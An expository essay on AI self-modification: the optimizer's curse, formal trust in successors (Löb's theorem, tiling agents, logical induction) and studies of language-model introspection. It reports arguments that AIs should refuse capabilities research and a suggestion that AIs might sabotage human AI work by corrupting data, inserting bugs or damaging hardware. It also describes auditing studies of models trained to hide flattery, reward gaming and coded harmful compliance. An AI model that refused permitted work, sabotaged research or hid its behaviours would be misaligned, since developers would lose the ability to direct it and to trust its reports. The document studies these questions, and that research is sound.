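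The agent would get the constant bound instead if whoever was in charge at each later step still had the original values and made estimates that accurate. An agent can ensure this if it knows its successor, but not if it may have misjudged the successor's values or forecasting ability. A successor whose estimates are off by 0.1 might then choose another whose estimates are off by 1. Whether errors accumulate therefore depends on whether modifications preserve the ability to foresee the next modification, and the agent has to forecast that too.

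Being within 0.01 is also a strange standard of accuracy. A forecast can meet it while completely missing a collapse at step 67, because the lost utility, discounted to step 1, is less than 0.01. If the forecast misses an immediate collapse, it is wrong by 10 and neither theorem offers any protection. The experiments on language models don't supply a value for ε, because they score forecasts of behaviour rather than of lost utility.

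### Choosing the change that looks best

So far we have assumed that the agent's errors stay within a fixed limit, however many modifications it considers. In practice, an agent that compares many noisy estimates and picks the highest tends to pick one that is too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option turns out worse than estimated on average, even if no individual estimate is biased. The highest estimate is usually high partly because the option is good and partly because its error happened to be favourable.

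Suppose an agent considers ten modifications that make no difference. Its estimate of each one's value is the true value, zero, plus random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.54, so a change that makes no difference looks about one and a half standard deviations better than staying the same, and it passes the current-value test. With three modifications, the average is 0.85.

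The effect is weaker when some options are better than others, but Smith and Winkler found in a 2007 correction that it shrinks more slowly than they had first reported. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, a decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22.

Adopting a useless change does little harm in itself. The danger is greater when most of the available changes are harmful. If a modification's true effect is one standard deviation below zero, the agent will mistake it for an improvement about 16% of the time. If the agent considers ten such modifications with independent errors, the chance that at least one looks like an improvement is 82%.

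In at least one setting, most changes do seem to be harmful. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, tested them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also scored the versions on 600 questions not used for selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

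When the models chose their instructions using 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on fresh ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a follow-up with a newer model that started from an already competent instruction, runs with 16 questions showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but on fresh questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other.

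These models tested their changes before adopting them, so the errors came from testing on too few questions. An agent that forecasts the effects of changes without testing them faces the same problem whenever its forecasts are noisy and it picks the change with the best forecast.

The standard remedy is to trust high estimates less. If *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects and *e* that of the errors, the agent should multiply the winner's apparent advantage over the average candidate by s²/(s² + e²). This halves the advantage when *s* and *e* are equal and reduces it to zero when the candidates don't really differ. Hu and Tang found that such rules improved single decisions, mostly by accepting fewer changes, but did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored highest. The correction also requires the agent to know how large its errors usually are.

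### Would a careful agent refuse?

An agent that knew this might decide not to modify itself at all. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent with explicit knowledge of its own limits would be more reluctant to modify itself, but they leave the question open. In their model such knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that capable systems would be reluctant to improve themselves. He starts from the usual argument that people should be wary of building AI systems more capable than themselves, because such systems might pursue goals that conflict with their makers'. He argues that an AI system considering a more capable successor has the same reason to be wary. The LessWrong post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*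 similarly argues that if aligning a more intelligent agent is hard, it is also hard for an AI that wants its improved version to share its goals.

Salib argues that an AI may not be able to pass its goal on to a successor, because the goal a system learns may differ from the one used to train it. Suppose developers reward a system for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster and learns to value casting. It is better at earning the reward, but the first system wanted bent metal and would see it as a failure and a competitor for resources. The first system can't copy its real goal directly into the successor either, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

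Salib expects AI systems to acquire three abilities in this order: seeing this risk, improving themselves, and aligning an improved version with their own goals. His reason is that each ability seems to require most of what the previous one requires, and more. A system that can improve itself would then already understand the danger but not yet know how to avoid it. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if it were up to the AI systems.

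In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim makes a related appeal to AI systems themselves, arguing that an AI that helps build a more capable model is helping to build its own replacement, and that the developer will try to give the replacement the company's goals. A commenter on the post described a tabletop exercise in which misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves because they didn't expect to be able to control the result. People played the AIs, so the exercise mainly shows that the argument can persuade people.

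Engineers can also make a system reluctant to change itself. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent that changes itself only when a proposed change passes a statistical test. The agent has a fixed allowance for the risk of wrongly accepting a change and uses a smaller part of it on each new proposal. If the evidence is inconclusive, the agent stays as it is, possibly indefinitely. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) warns that limiting the chance of even one false acceptance can block useful changes, and proposes a less strict criterion modelled on the limits scientists set on the proportion of false discoveries.

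### Why it might go ahead anyway

The current-value test allows an agent to accept some risky changes. Suppose the chess agent wins 60% of its games, which is worth 6, and is considering an upgrade that would let it win 95%, worth 9.5. The upgrade might destroy its interest in winning, which would leave it with 0. The agent should accept if it thinks its goal has more than a 63% chance of surviving, since 0.63 × 9.5 is about 6. More generally, the extra power of a successor that keeps some of the important goals may outweigh the risk of losing the rest, as a commenter argues on the LessWrong question *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* ("foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement). *If Anyone Builds It* likewise predicts that AI systems that can improve themselves will do so, because being smarter helps with almost any aim.

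A system might also become more capable in ways that put its goals at less risk, such as running on faster hardware or making copies of itself. Salib replies that copies could become rivals. If a system wants to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, each copy will want to maximise the amount that it bends. Building better hardware might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and running much faster might change what the system wants. In replies on the Alignment Forum, Salib accepts that some improvements are safer than others but expects the safer ones to bring smaller gains. This is probably the weakest part of his case, because several small improvements, each fairly safe, might still add up to a large one, although the risk would add up too.

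Aligning a successor may also be easier for an AI than for people. The same commenter on the LessWrong question notes that an AI could inspect itself more closely than people can inspect themselves, and could experiment on copies. Its successor would resemble it much more than an AI resembles a human. If so, an AI could learn to pass on its own goals reliably while people still had no way to give it theirs. Salib argues that if alignment turned out to be easy, people would probably solve it first and be safe, but that doesn't follow if the problem is easier for the AI.

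Competition could push a system to build a successor even if it would rather wait. Another commenter on Manheim's post observes that an AI may reason that if it refuses, another company's AI will build one. Training may also favour systems that believe their alignment methods work, since those systems get more research done. Salib hopes that AI systems could cooperate better than people do, for example by showing each other their code. He also suggests that they might stop people from building dangerous AI by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware, but this behaviour would worry the people responsible for them.

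A system's refusal may not stop training, because developers usually decide whether training goes ahead. Manheim concedes that if a system refuses, the company can keep trying until it gets one that complies.

The optimizer's curse is another problem. Suppose a hundred systems each estimate their chance of surviving an upgrade with their goals intact, and only those with high estimates proceed. Even if the estimates are right on average, the systems that proceed will tend to be the ones that overestimated their chances.

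## Whether a successor can be trusted without being predicted

The theorems of Everitt and colleagues and of Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent knows exactly which policy it installs. No agent can know this if the modification makes it much more capable. Someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play just as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) concludes that a self-improving agent has to reason about its successors abstractly. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced much of the work on this problem.

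### Reasoning in general terms

People often trust reasoning they can't predict. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't predict its next move, but they had good reason to believe it would try to win because they knew how it searched through possible games. The Alignment Forum's page on Vingean reflection uses this example to argue that an agent should refer to its successor's actions only in general statements, such as "whatever the successor does will be safe", and not in specific ones, such as "the successor will close valve 3". The same page notes that a chess player who decides to think for another minute is in a similar position, since the player can't foresee those thoughts but expects them to help win the game.

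How hard it is to trust a successor without predicting its actions depends on what the successor has to do. MIRI's technical research agenda compares a military drone with an AI that acts as a general. Existing methods of checking programs could show that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general has to invent strategies for a whole war, and nobody could check them all in advance.

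Standard decision theory offers little help. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that it assumes an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent that had read its successor's code would therefore already know everything its successor would do, and would never have to trust it without predicting it. Researchers turned to formal proof instead, because a proof can establish something about all of a program's actions without listing them.

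### A machine that waits for proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving system of this kind in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, its utility function and whatever it knows about its environment. Part of the program is a proof searcher, which works systematically through possible rewrites and possible proofs about them. The machine runs a rewrite as soon as it finds a proof that

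E[*u* | rewrite now] > E[*u* | keep searching]

This is a strict form of the current-value test that requires a proof instead of a forecast. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise expected utility from 6 to 7, but continuing to search would raise it to 9. The inequality is false, so the machine can't prove it (if its axioms are true) and keeps searching. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls every rewrite the machine makes globally optimal. The machine may rewrite any part of itself. Schmidhuber's *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, notes that the machine could even delete its proof searcher if it proved that this was best.

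"Optimal" here depends on what the machine can prove from its axioms. It is rarely possible to prove that one program will do better than another in a real environment, and the machine skips any improvement it can't prove. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber argues that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans won't find one either. But people adopt changes because they worked in trials, and AI systems that rewrite their own code now do the same.

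A deeper problem arises when a rewrite gives the machine a new proof searcher, which will approve later rewrites. To show that the first rewrite is useful, the machine has to show that the later ones will be too. It can't predict what they will be, only that the new searcher will have proved them useful, so it has to trust those proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examined this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Imagine an agent that controls the valves of a water tank. Its goal, G, is that the tank never overflows. The agent reasons in a formal system T, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, and takes an action b only if T proves b → G, "if I do b, the tank never overflows". It is considering handing control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It would like to argue as follows:

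1. The successor will do b only if T proves b → G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does, the tank never overflows.

The agent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 is the obstacle, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the sentence inside T that expresses "T proves φ". For any system T that can do basic arithmetic,

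if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

In words, if T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ.

Let φ be "if I open every inlet and close the drain, the tank never overflows". If the agent could prove line 2 for all sentences, it could prove □φ → φ for this one. By Löb's theorem it could then prove φ, and its own rule would allow it to open every inlet and close the drain, which would flood the building. It could prove "0 = 1" in the same way. A consistent system therefore can't prove line 2 in general. It can prove line 2 for sentences it has already proved, but to rely on those cases the agent would have to check the successor's possible actions one at a time, which the Vingean principle rules out.

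To prove Löb's theorem, suppose T proves □φ → φ. Logicians can construct a sentence ψ equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proved ψ, it could also prove □ψ, since checking a proof is mechanical, and ψ and □ψ together imply φ. T can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Combined with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ. It therefore also proves □ψ, and φ follows from □ψ → φ.

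An agent that relies on proof runs into a contradiction if it trusts its successor on the grounds that the two reason alike and its own reasoning is sound. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the two dangers as inconsistency and conservatism. An agent that trusts its own proof system in general will believe any statement, true or false, while one that doesn't will reject a safe successor with the same goal and rules.

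### Weaker and weaker successors

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be an ordinary system of arithmetic. T₁ contains everything in T₀, plus the sentence "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can complete the argument about the water tank for a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ includes line 2 for T₂ as an axiom. The T₂ successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀.

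The chain stops at T₀. An agent that uses T₀ can still run the tank, but it can't approve any further successor by this general argument. A designer who starts with T₁₀₀₀ gets a thousand modifications. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because any sequence of steps down through such levels ends after finitely many. Even if each successor is faster and better informed than the last, it is less able to vouch for others.

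If the designer instead builds an endless sequence of agents, each of which trusts the next, they can fall into the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent wants the button in front of it to be pressed someday, no matter when. The first agent reasons that tomorrow's successor will either press the button or make sure that a later one does, so it doesn't press the button itself. Every successor reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses it. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that trust their future selves without a reason as usually consistent but untrustworthy.

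Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, showed that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves without running into the paradoxes, provided they can prove some convenient facts about their surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant caution that the results apply only to limited ways of making decisions. The agent with the water tank, for example, is a satisficer, which accepts any action that meets its standard. An agent that seeks the best action would also need to establish that its successor's choices will be better than the alternatives.

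People can still demand proofs despite Löb's theorem. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to every modification, and argues that better verification tools and language models make this worth trying again. If a fixed checker examines the proofs and no modification can alter it, the people who built the checker can vouch for it from outside, so the program never has to. The obstacle from Löb's theorem returns if the program is also allowed to replace the checker.

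### Exact knowledge of one's own beliefs

Most trust isn't based on proof, and an agent might need only to believe that its successor is very probably safe. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. That removes one obstacle, but a probabilistic agent must still be able to hold beliefs about its own beliefs without contradicting itself.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They proved that there is a way to assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities, such that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

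if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

An agent with these beliefs knows its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly. A sentence S that is equivalent to "P(S) is less than 0.5" shows why exact knowledge is impossible. If the agent gave S a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that S was true and should have given it 1. If it gave S 0.6, it would be certain that S was false and should have given it 0. So P(S) must be 0.5. The agent is sure that P(S) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and equally sure of any narrower range around 0.5, but it can't tell whether P(S) is exactly 0.5 or slightly below.

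The theorem guarantees that an agent can know what it believes now, but not that those beliefs are correct, and it doesn't cover the agent's future beliefs or its actions. It proves that such probabilities exist but doesn't give a practical way to compute them. According to MIRI's agenda, many of the obstacles from formal logic carried over into early probabilistic systems. Fallenstein's working paper *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014) showed that an agent reasoning with these probabilities can again put off pressing the button forever.

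### Self-trust in logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) came closer to what a self-improving agent needs. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them as it runs. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, where a bet priced at 0.3 pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. By definition, no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader could exploit any pattern of mistakes that was easy to spot, so such patterns have to disappear.

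Two results concern the inductor's view of its future. Let Eₙ be its expectation on day n, m a later day, and X an unknown quantity. Then

Eₙ[X] ≈ Eₙ[Eₘ[X]]

The inductor's current estimates match what it expects its later estimates to be. It won't settle into assigning a statement a 30% chance of being true while predicting that it will assign 60% tomorrow.

The self-trust theorem for logical inductors describes what probability an inductor would assign to a claim if it learned the probability it will assign later. Suppose it now gives a 10% chance that the billionth decimal digit of √2 is 7. If it learns that on day m it will give this more than an 80% chance, it should now give it at least about an 80% chance. It can therefore trust its future probability without knowing what calculation will lead to it, as the Vingean principle requires.

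The precise version has to deal with sentences like S. Let φ be "on day m, I will give φ a probability below 0.5". If the inductor learned that its future probability was at least 0.5, it would know that φ was false and give it a probability of 0, not 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes the solution as access to future beliefs with limited precision. Instead of asking whether the future probability Pₘ(φ) is above p, the theorem uses a weight w. The weight is 0 up to p, rises steadily, and reaches 1 at p + δ, where δ is a small margin. With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.02, a future probability of 0.81 gets a weight of 0.5. The theorem then states that

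Eₙ[φ × w] ≳ p × Eₙ[w]

where φ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that must decide on a modification by a deadline therefore can't tell from the theorem whether it has been thinking long enough for its beliefs to be reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies the condition, but it is far too slow for practical use.

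The theorem also assumes that the future self is the same algorithm after more thinking, so it doesn't cover a modification that changes how the agent forms beliefs. It applies only to beliefs, not decisions. An agent could accept everything its successor will believe about water tanks and still not know whether the successor will want to keep them from overflowing. Beliefs about actions are another problem, because a bet on what would follow from an action pays out only if the agent takes that action. If the agent never takes it, nothing corrects a wrong price for the bet.

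### Trusting a later decision

More recent work again includes the agent's choice of action. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance to modify that self, it doesn't prefer to. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them, so they can repeat from one version of the agent to the next, like tiles across a floor.

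Shared values aren't enough to let an agent trust a successor without predicting it. Suppose a being called Omega can predict an agent perfectly and tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that follows the usual theories of rational choice would refuse. Before the toss, that agent would want to rewrite itself so that it would pay, even though its goal, money, stays the same throughout. The theorems of Everitt and colleagues don't cover this case, because in their setting the environment can't respond to what the agent would have done.

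Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew anything about its situation, so it pays the $10 without having to rewrite itself. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once and never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided the world reacts only to its behaviour and not to how it computes that behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice in advance, leaving no later decision to trust.

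In the other version, the agent chooses each response separately, without knowing what its other responses will be. This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice wiped in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice will be red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red. If it could force itself to press green the second time, it would do so, press green the first time too and collect $10.

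Their main theorem rules out such failures by assumption. It concludes that for any self-modifying action aₘ,

E[*u* | aₘ] ≤ max E[*u* | a]

where the maximum is over all actions *a* that don't modify the agent. Suppose the agent with the water tank could rewrite itself today so that it is bound to open the drain in tomorrow's storm. The proof has five steps:

1. Forcing that choice is worth the same as leaving itself alone and then opening the drain anyway.
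2. This can't be worth more than the best combination of an action today and a response tomorrow.
3. The agent expects that choosing the response from that best combination tomorrow will achieve the full value of the combination.
4. It expects that the response its later self finds best will be the one from that combination.
5. It knows that its later self will choose whatever response it finds best.

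So the agent gains nothing by forcing the choice, and it reaches this conclusion without knowing what it will do in the storm.

The theorem depends mostly on step 3. Demski and colleagues compare this step to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. If the agent thought that the best combination was worth 10 but that its later self would achieve only 8, it would want to force any response worth 9. The theorem also covers only modifications that change exactly one response, work with certainty and can't set off further modifications, whereas fine-tuning changes more responses than anyone can list. Demski and colleagues expect to loosen these restrictions but not to remove them all, because an agent that learns from experience can never see all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

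A second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the assumption of certainty. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement and says it assumes every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the idea came from Garrabrant, who suggested that instances of the agent could communicate with each other.

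*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens step 3 by allowing the later self to fall short of the best value by up to ε. A self-modification can then look better than leaving the agent alone by at most the same ε. If the agent also faces the same choices repeatedly and learns what they are worth, its average shortfall tends to zero. The failures may still never stop, because a shortfall of 1 in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on also has an average that tends to zero. The ε bound limits only how attractive a single modification can look, so it doesn't contradict the growing loss that Tětek and colleagues found over a long series of modifications.

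In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski was still looking for the next theorem. One difficulty is that an updateless agent needs a prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence. This requirement is demanding when people have to decide whether to trust an AI system whose concepts may be quite different from theirs. Demski's 2026 research plan for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, addresses that case by representing human scientific progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another. The aim is to work out when the first should trust the second.

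### Does any of this apply to neural networks?

Löb's theorem restricts reasoning by formal proof, but a language model doesn't search for a proof that a training run is safe before approving it. Nobody can work out a utility function from the model's weights, either.

The theorem may be avoidable even for far more capable systems. Demski argued for this research in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), and a commenter on the Alignment Forum replied that it might be more useful to assume a learning algorithm that stays fixed while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. Ordinary fine-tuning fits that description because it changes the weights but leaves the training procedure as people wrote it. This answer works only while the AI doesn't redesign the training procedure or decide for itself which successors to build.

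Fallenstein and Soares grant that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. They defend proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning, from which more realistic methods might follow. MIRI's agenda adds that people already use formal methods where failure would be very harmful, as in autopilot software, and that an AI system might use them before a dangerous self-modification. These are reasons to study the problem, but they don't show that the theorems describe language models. Demski and colleagues say that such results have "a long way to go" before they offer much practical advice.

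The Vingean principle is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on formal logic. A model that judges a training run can't work out every answer the trained model will give, so it needs some general reason to trust that model. Deep Blue's programmers had such a reason because they had written its search procedure. Nobody writes the procedures inside a neural network, so neither the model nor its developers can argue from a design that whatever the network does will serve a certain goal.

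But the principle rules out only complete prediction. Fine-tuning on a thousand business conversations may not make a model any more capable, and even if it did, a forecaster wouldn't need to predict each answer. Chen and colleagues asked whether training would increase a particular kind of misbehaviour, and a forecaster may be able to answer a general question like that about the successor without simulating the trained model.

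## The case that language models have knowledge of themselves

A model needs to know how it already behaves to judge whether a modification would be an improvement. There is some evidence that language models can know this, even when they acquired the behaviour only recently. Researchers gathered much of it by modifying models and then questioning them, so it concerns what a model can report after a modification rather than what it can predict beforehand.

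### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder and colleagues started the current dispute with an experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave each model short tasks, such as continuing a list of countries, finishing a sentence from Wikipedia, or deciding whether a company should raise its prices. For each task, they asked the model to predict a property of its answer, such as the second letter or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

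At first the models scored only about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. This was partly because they refused to answer about half of these questions, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong predictions.

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on types of task left out of the training. For instance, a model might learn to predict the second letter of its Wikipedia completions, then have to predict the second letter of the animal it would name next in a list. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

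The models could have improved by learning patterns in the examples, without any other knowledge of themselves. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so Llama's advantage didn't come from greater ability. GPT-4o likewise predicted itself more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when it predicted itself.

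The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how much their answers varied. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On a test of this kind, self-prediction training cut the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies from 23 points to 8.7. Training a model to predict a different model reduced the gap only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each question, so the models hadn't learned these frequencies directly from them.

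### Self-prediction after a modification

Binder and colleagues next took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. In the researchers' illustration, the model continued the list "France, Japan, Portugal" with "Somalia" before this fine-tuning and with "China" afterward. The correct prediction for the second letter of its answer therefore changed from "o" to "h".

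On prompts where the fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o's answers, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4's results were similar and GPT-3.5's were weaker. The models' self-predictions had therefore shifted with their behaviour, although nobody had trained the models to make that shift. The predictions were still poor, and more than two fifths of GPT-4o's matched neither its old behaviour nor its new behaviour.

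The researchers limited the fine-tuning to 1,000 examples because larger numbers made the models lose their ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing some self-prediction examples into the new training would help preserve this ability. This matters for an agent that modifies itself repeatedly, because training unrelated to self-knowledge can damage an ability it needs to judge its next modification.

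GPT-4o made all these predictions after the fine-tuning, and nobody asked it beforehand how a thousand of Claude's answers would change it.

### Where self-prediction fails

Even the trained models succeeded only when the answer was short. They did no better than if they had always guessed the most common outcome when they had to predict whether a film review they were about to write would be favourable, what they would call the main character of a story, or how long a response would be.

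People often challenge a model's answer by asking "Are you sure?", and models sometimes change their answer even when it was right. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 76.5%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

The training didn't give models a broader understanding of themselves either. On a general test of what a model knows about itself and its situation, GPT-4o scored 47% before self-prediction training and 48% after. A version trained on similar tasks that required no self-prediction scored 49%. The one clear gain was on a part of the test where models predict their own output, which is close to what they had practised. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the ability has no practical use at this level, because anyone can find out how a model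 will respond to a prompt by running the model on it.

### Is the model only answering a rephrased question?

Some readers of the study objected that it doesn't show introspection. During fine-tuning, a model may learn to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and treat the rest as an ordinary two-step question, working out which country comes next and then finding its second letter. Models can often do this without writing down the first step. For example, they can name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". On this view, Llama predicts Llama best because it is just answering the same question twice.

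Binder and colleagues accept that something like this may be happening, since self-simulation, the mechanism they propose, also has two steps. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", the network might first arrive at "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". They still count this as introspection, because the result is a fact about the model that another model couldn't work out from the training examples. GPT-4o couldn't learn to predict Llama's answers as well as Llama could, whereas any capable model can learn who Clinton's mother was. They also argue that if the task were just a rephrasing, the models should have been good at it before fine-tuning. Sceptics reply that the hypothetical wording confused the models until fine-tuning taught them to ignore it.

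The animal test doesn't settle whether language models have knowledge of themselves. A model that picks a new animal each time and gives its second letter will answer "a" exactly as often as it picks an animal with that second letter, such as a cat or a bat. It can do this without any information about how often it picks each animal.

The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as "introspection". For predicting the effects of a modification, the mechanism matters more than the name. Self-simulation would explain why GPT-4o's predictions changed along with its behaviour, since after fine-tuning it was running its new weights. It would also explain the failures with long answers, because a network can't compose a whole film review internally before producing the first word. But even an accurate self-simulation run before fine-tuning would give the model's old answers.

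A model with general knowledge of its own character could make better predictions. Someone who knows they dislike violent films can predict that they will give one a bad review without composing the review in their head. If models have such knowledge, they might be able to reason about how their character would change after modification.

### Describing a habit learned in training

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such general knowledge. They fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as making risky decisions, but the examples never described the habit. When they asked a model trained on risky decisions how it tended to choose between two lotteries, it described itself as risk-seeking. The prompt contained no examples of its choices, so the model must have drawn on something that the training had left in its weights.

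Self-simulation on a single prompt wouldn't be enough to produce this answer, because the model had to summarise many possible choices in a word or two. But it is less clear that the model knew something an outsider couldn't. Anyone who read the training examples could see that they all favoured risk, and another model given the same examples could presumably say so. The description would then not count as introspection by Binder and colleagues' definition. Lindsey disagrees, holding that the result requires a model to use privileged access to its own internals.

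Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) tested more detailed self-knowledge in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to give particular weights to different considerations when making decisions. For example, a model choosing between flats might learn to give rent three times as much weight as size. The researchers generated the weights at random, so the models couldn't guess them from people's usual preferences. The models could still report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made their reports more accurate.

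A simpler mechanism might explain some of these results. Lindsey cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model could learn only a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the numbers inside the network. The vector alone made the model take risks, and the model could still describe itself as a risk-taker. Lindsey considers this evidence of an introspective mechanism, but a vector that pushes everything the model writes towards the idea of risk might push its self-description the same way, without any introspection.

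### Training models to report what they have learned

Models don't reliably describe their own habits without help. Developers most want to know about habits that nobody meant to teach, as in emergent misalignment, or that somebody deliberately hid. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to report such habits.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into hundreds of versions, each with a behaviour they had chosen. One version played down the danger of fires, another brought up tidal pools in every conversation, and a third introduced mistakes when asked to correct spelling. The researchers then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the versions. With the adapter attached, each version learned to describe its own behaviour when asked. A second round of training taught the adapter to produce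 accurate descriptions rather than plausible but invented ones.

The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattering users or subtly promoting a country's interests. The makers had also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the investigator could use the adapter, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Ten guesses is generous, but the adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

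The reports were often incomplete. Nine other models answered harmful requests written in a secret code but behaved normally in plain English. With the adapter, seven of the nine revealed at least once that they no longer refused harmful requests, but none mentioned the code. Another model had learned dozens of tricks for pleasing the scoring system used in its training. It admitted to 16 out of 52 of these tricks with the adapter and 2 without it, but never said that it was trying to get high scores. Someone who knew that aim could make a reasonable guess about what the model would do in a new situation, which would be hard to do from the 16 tricks alone.

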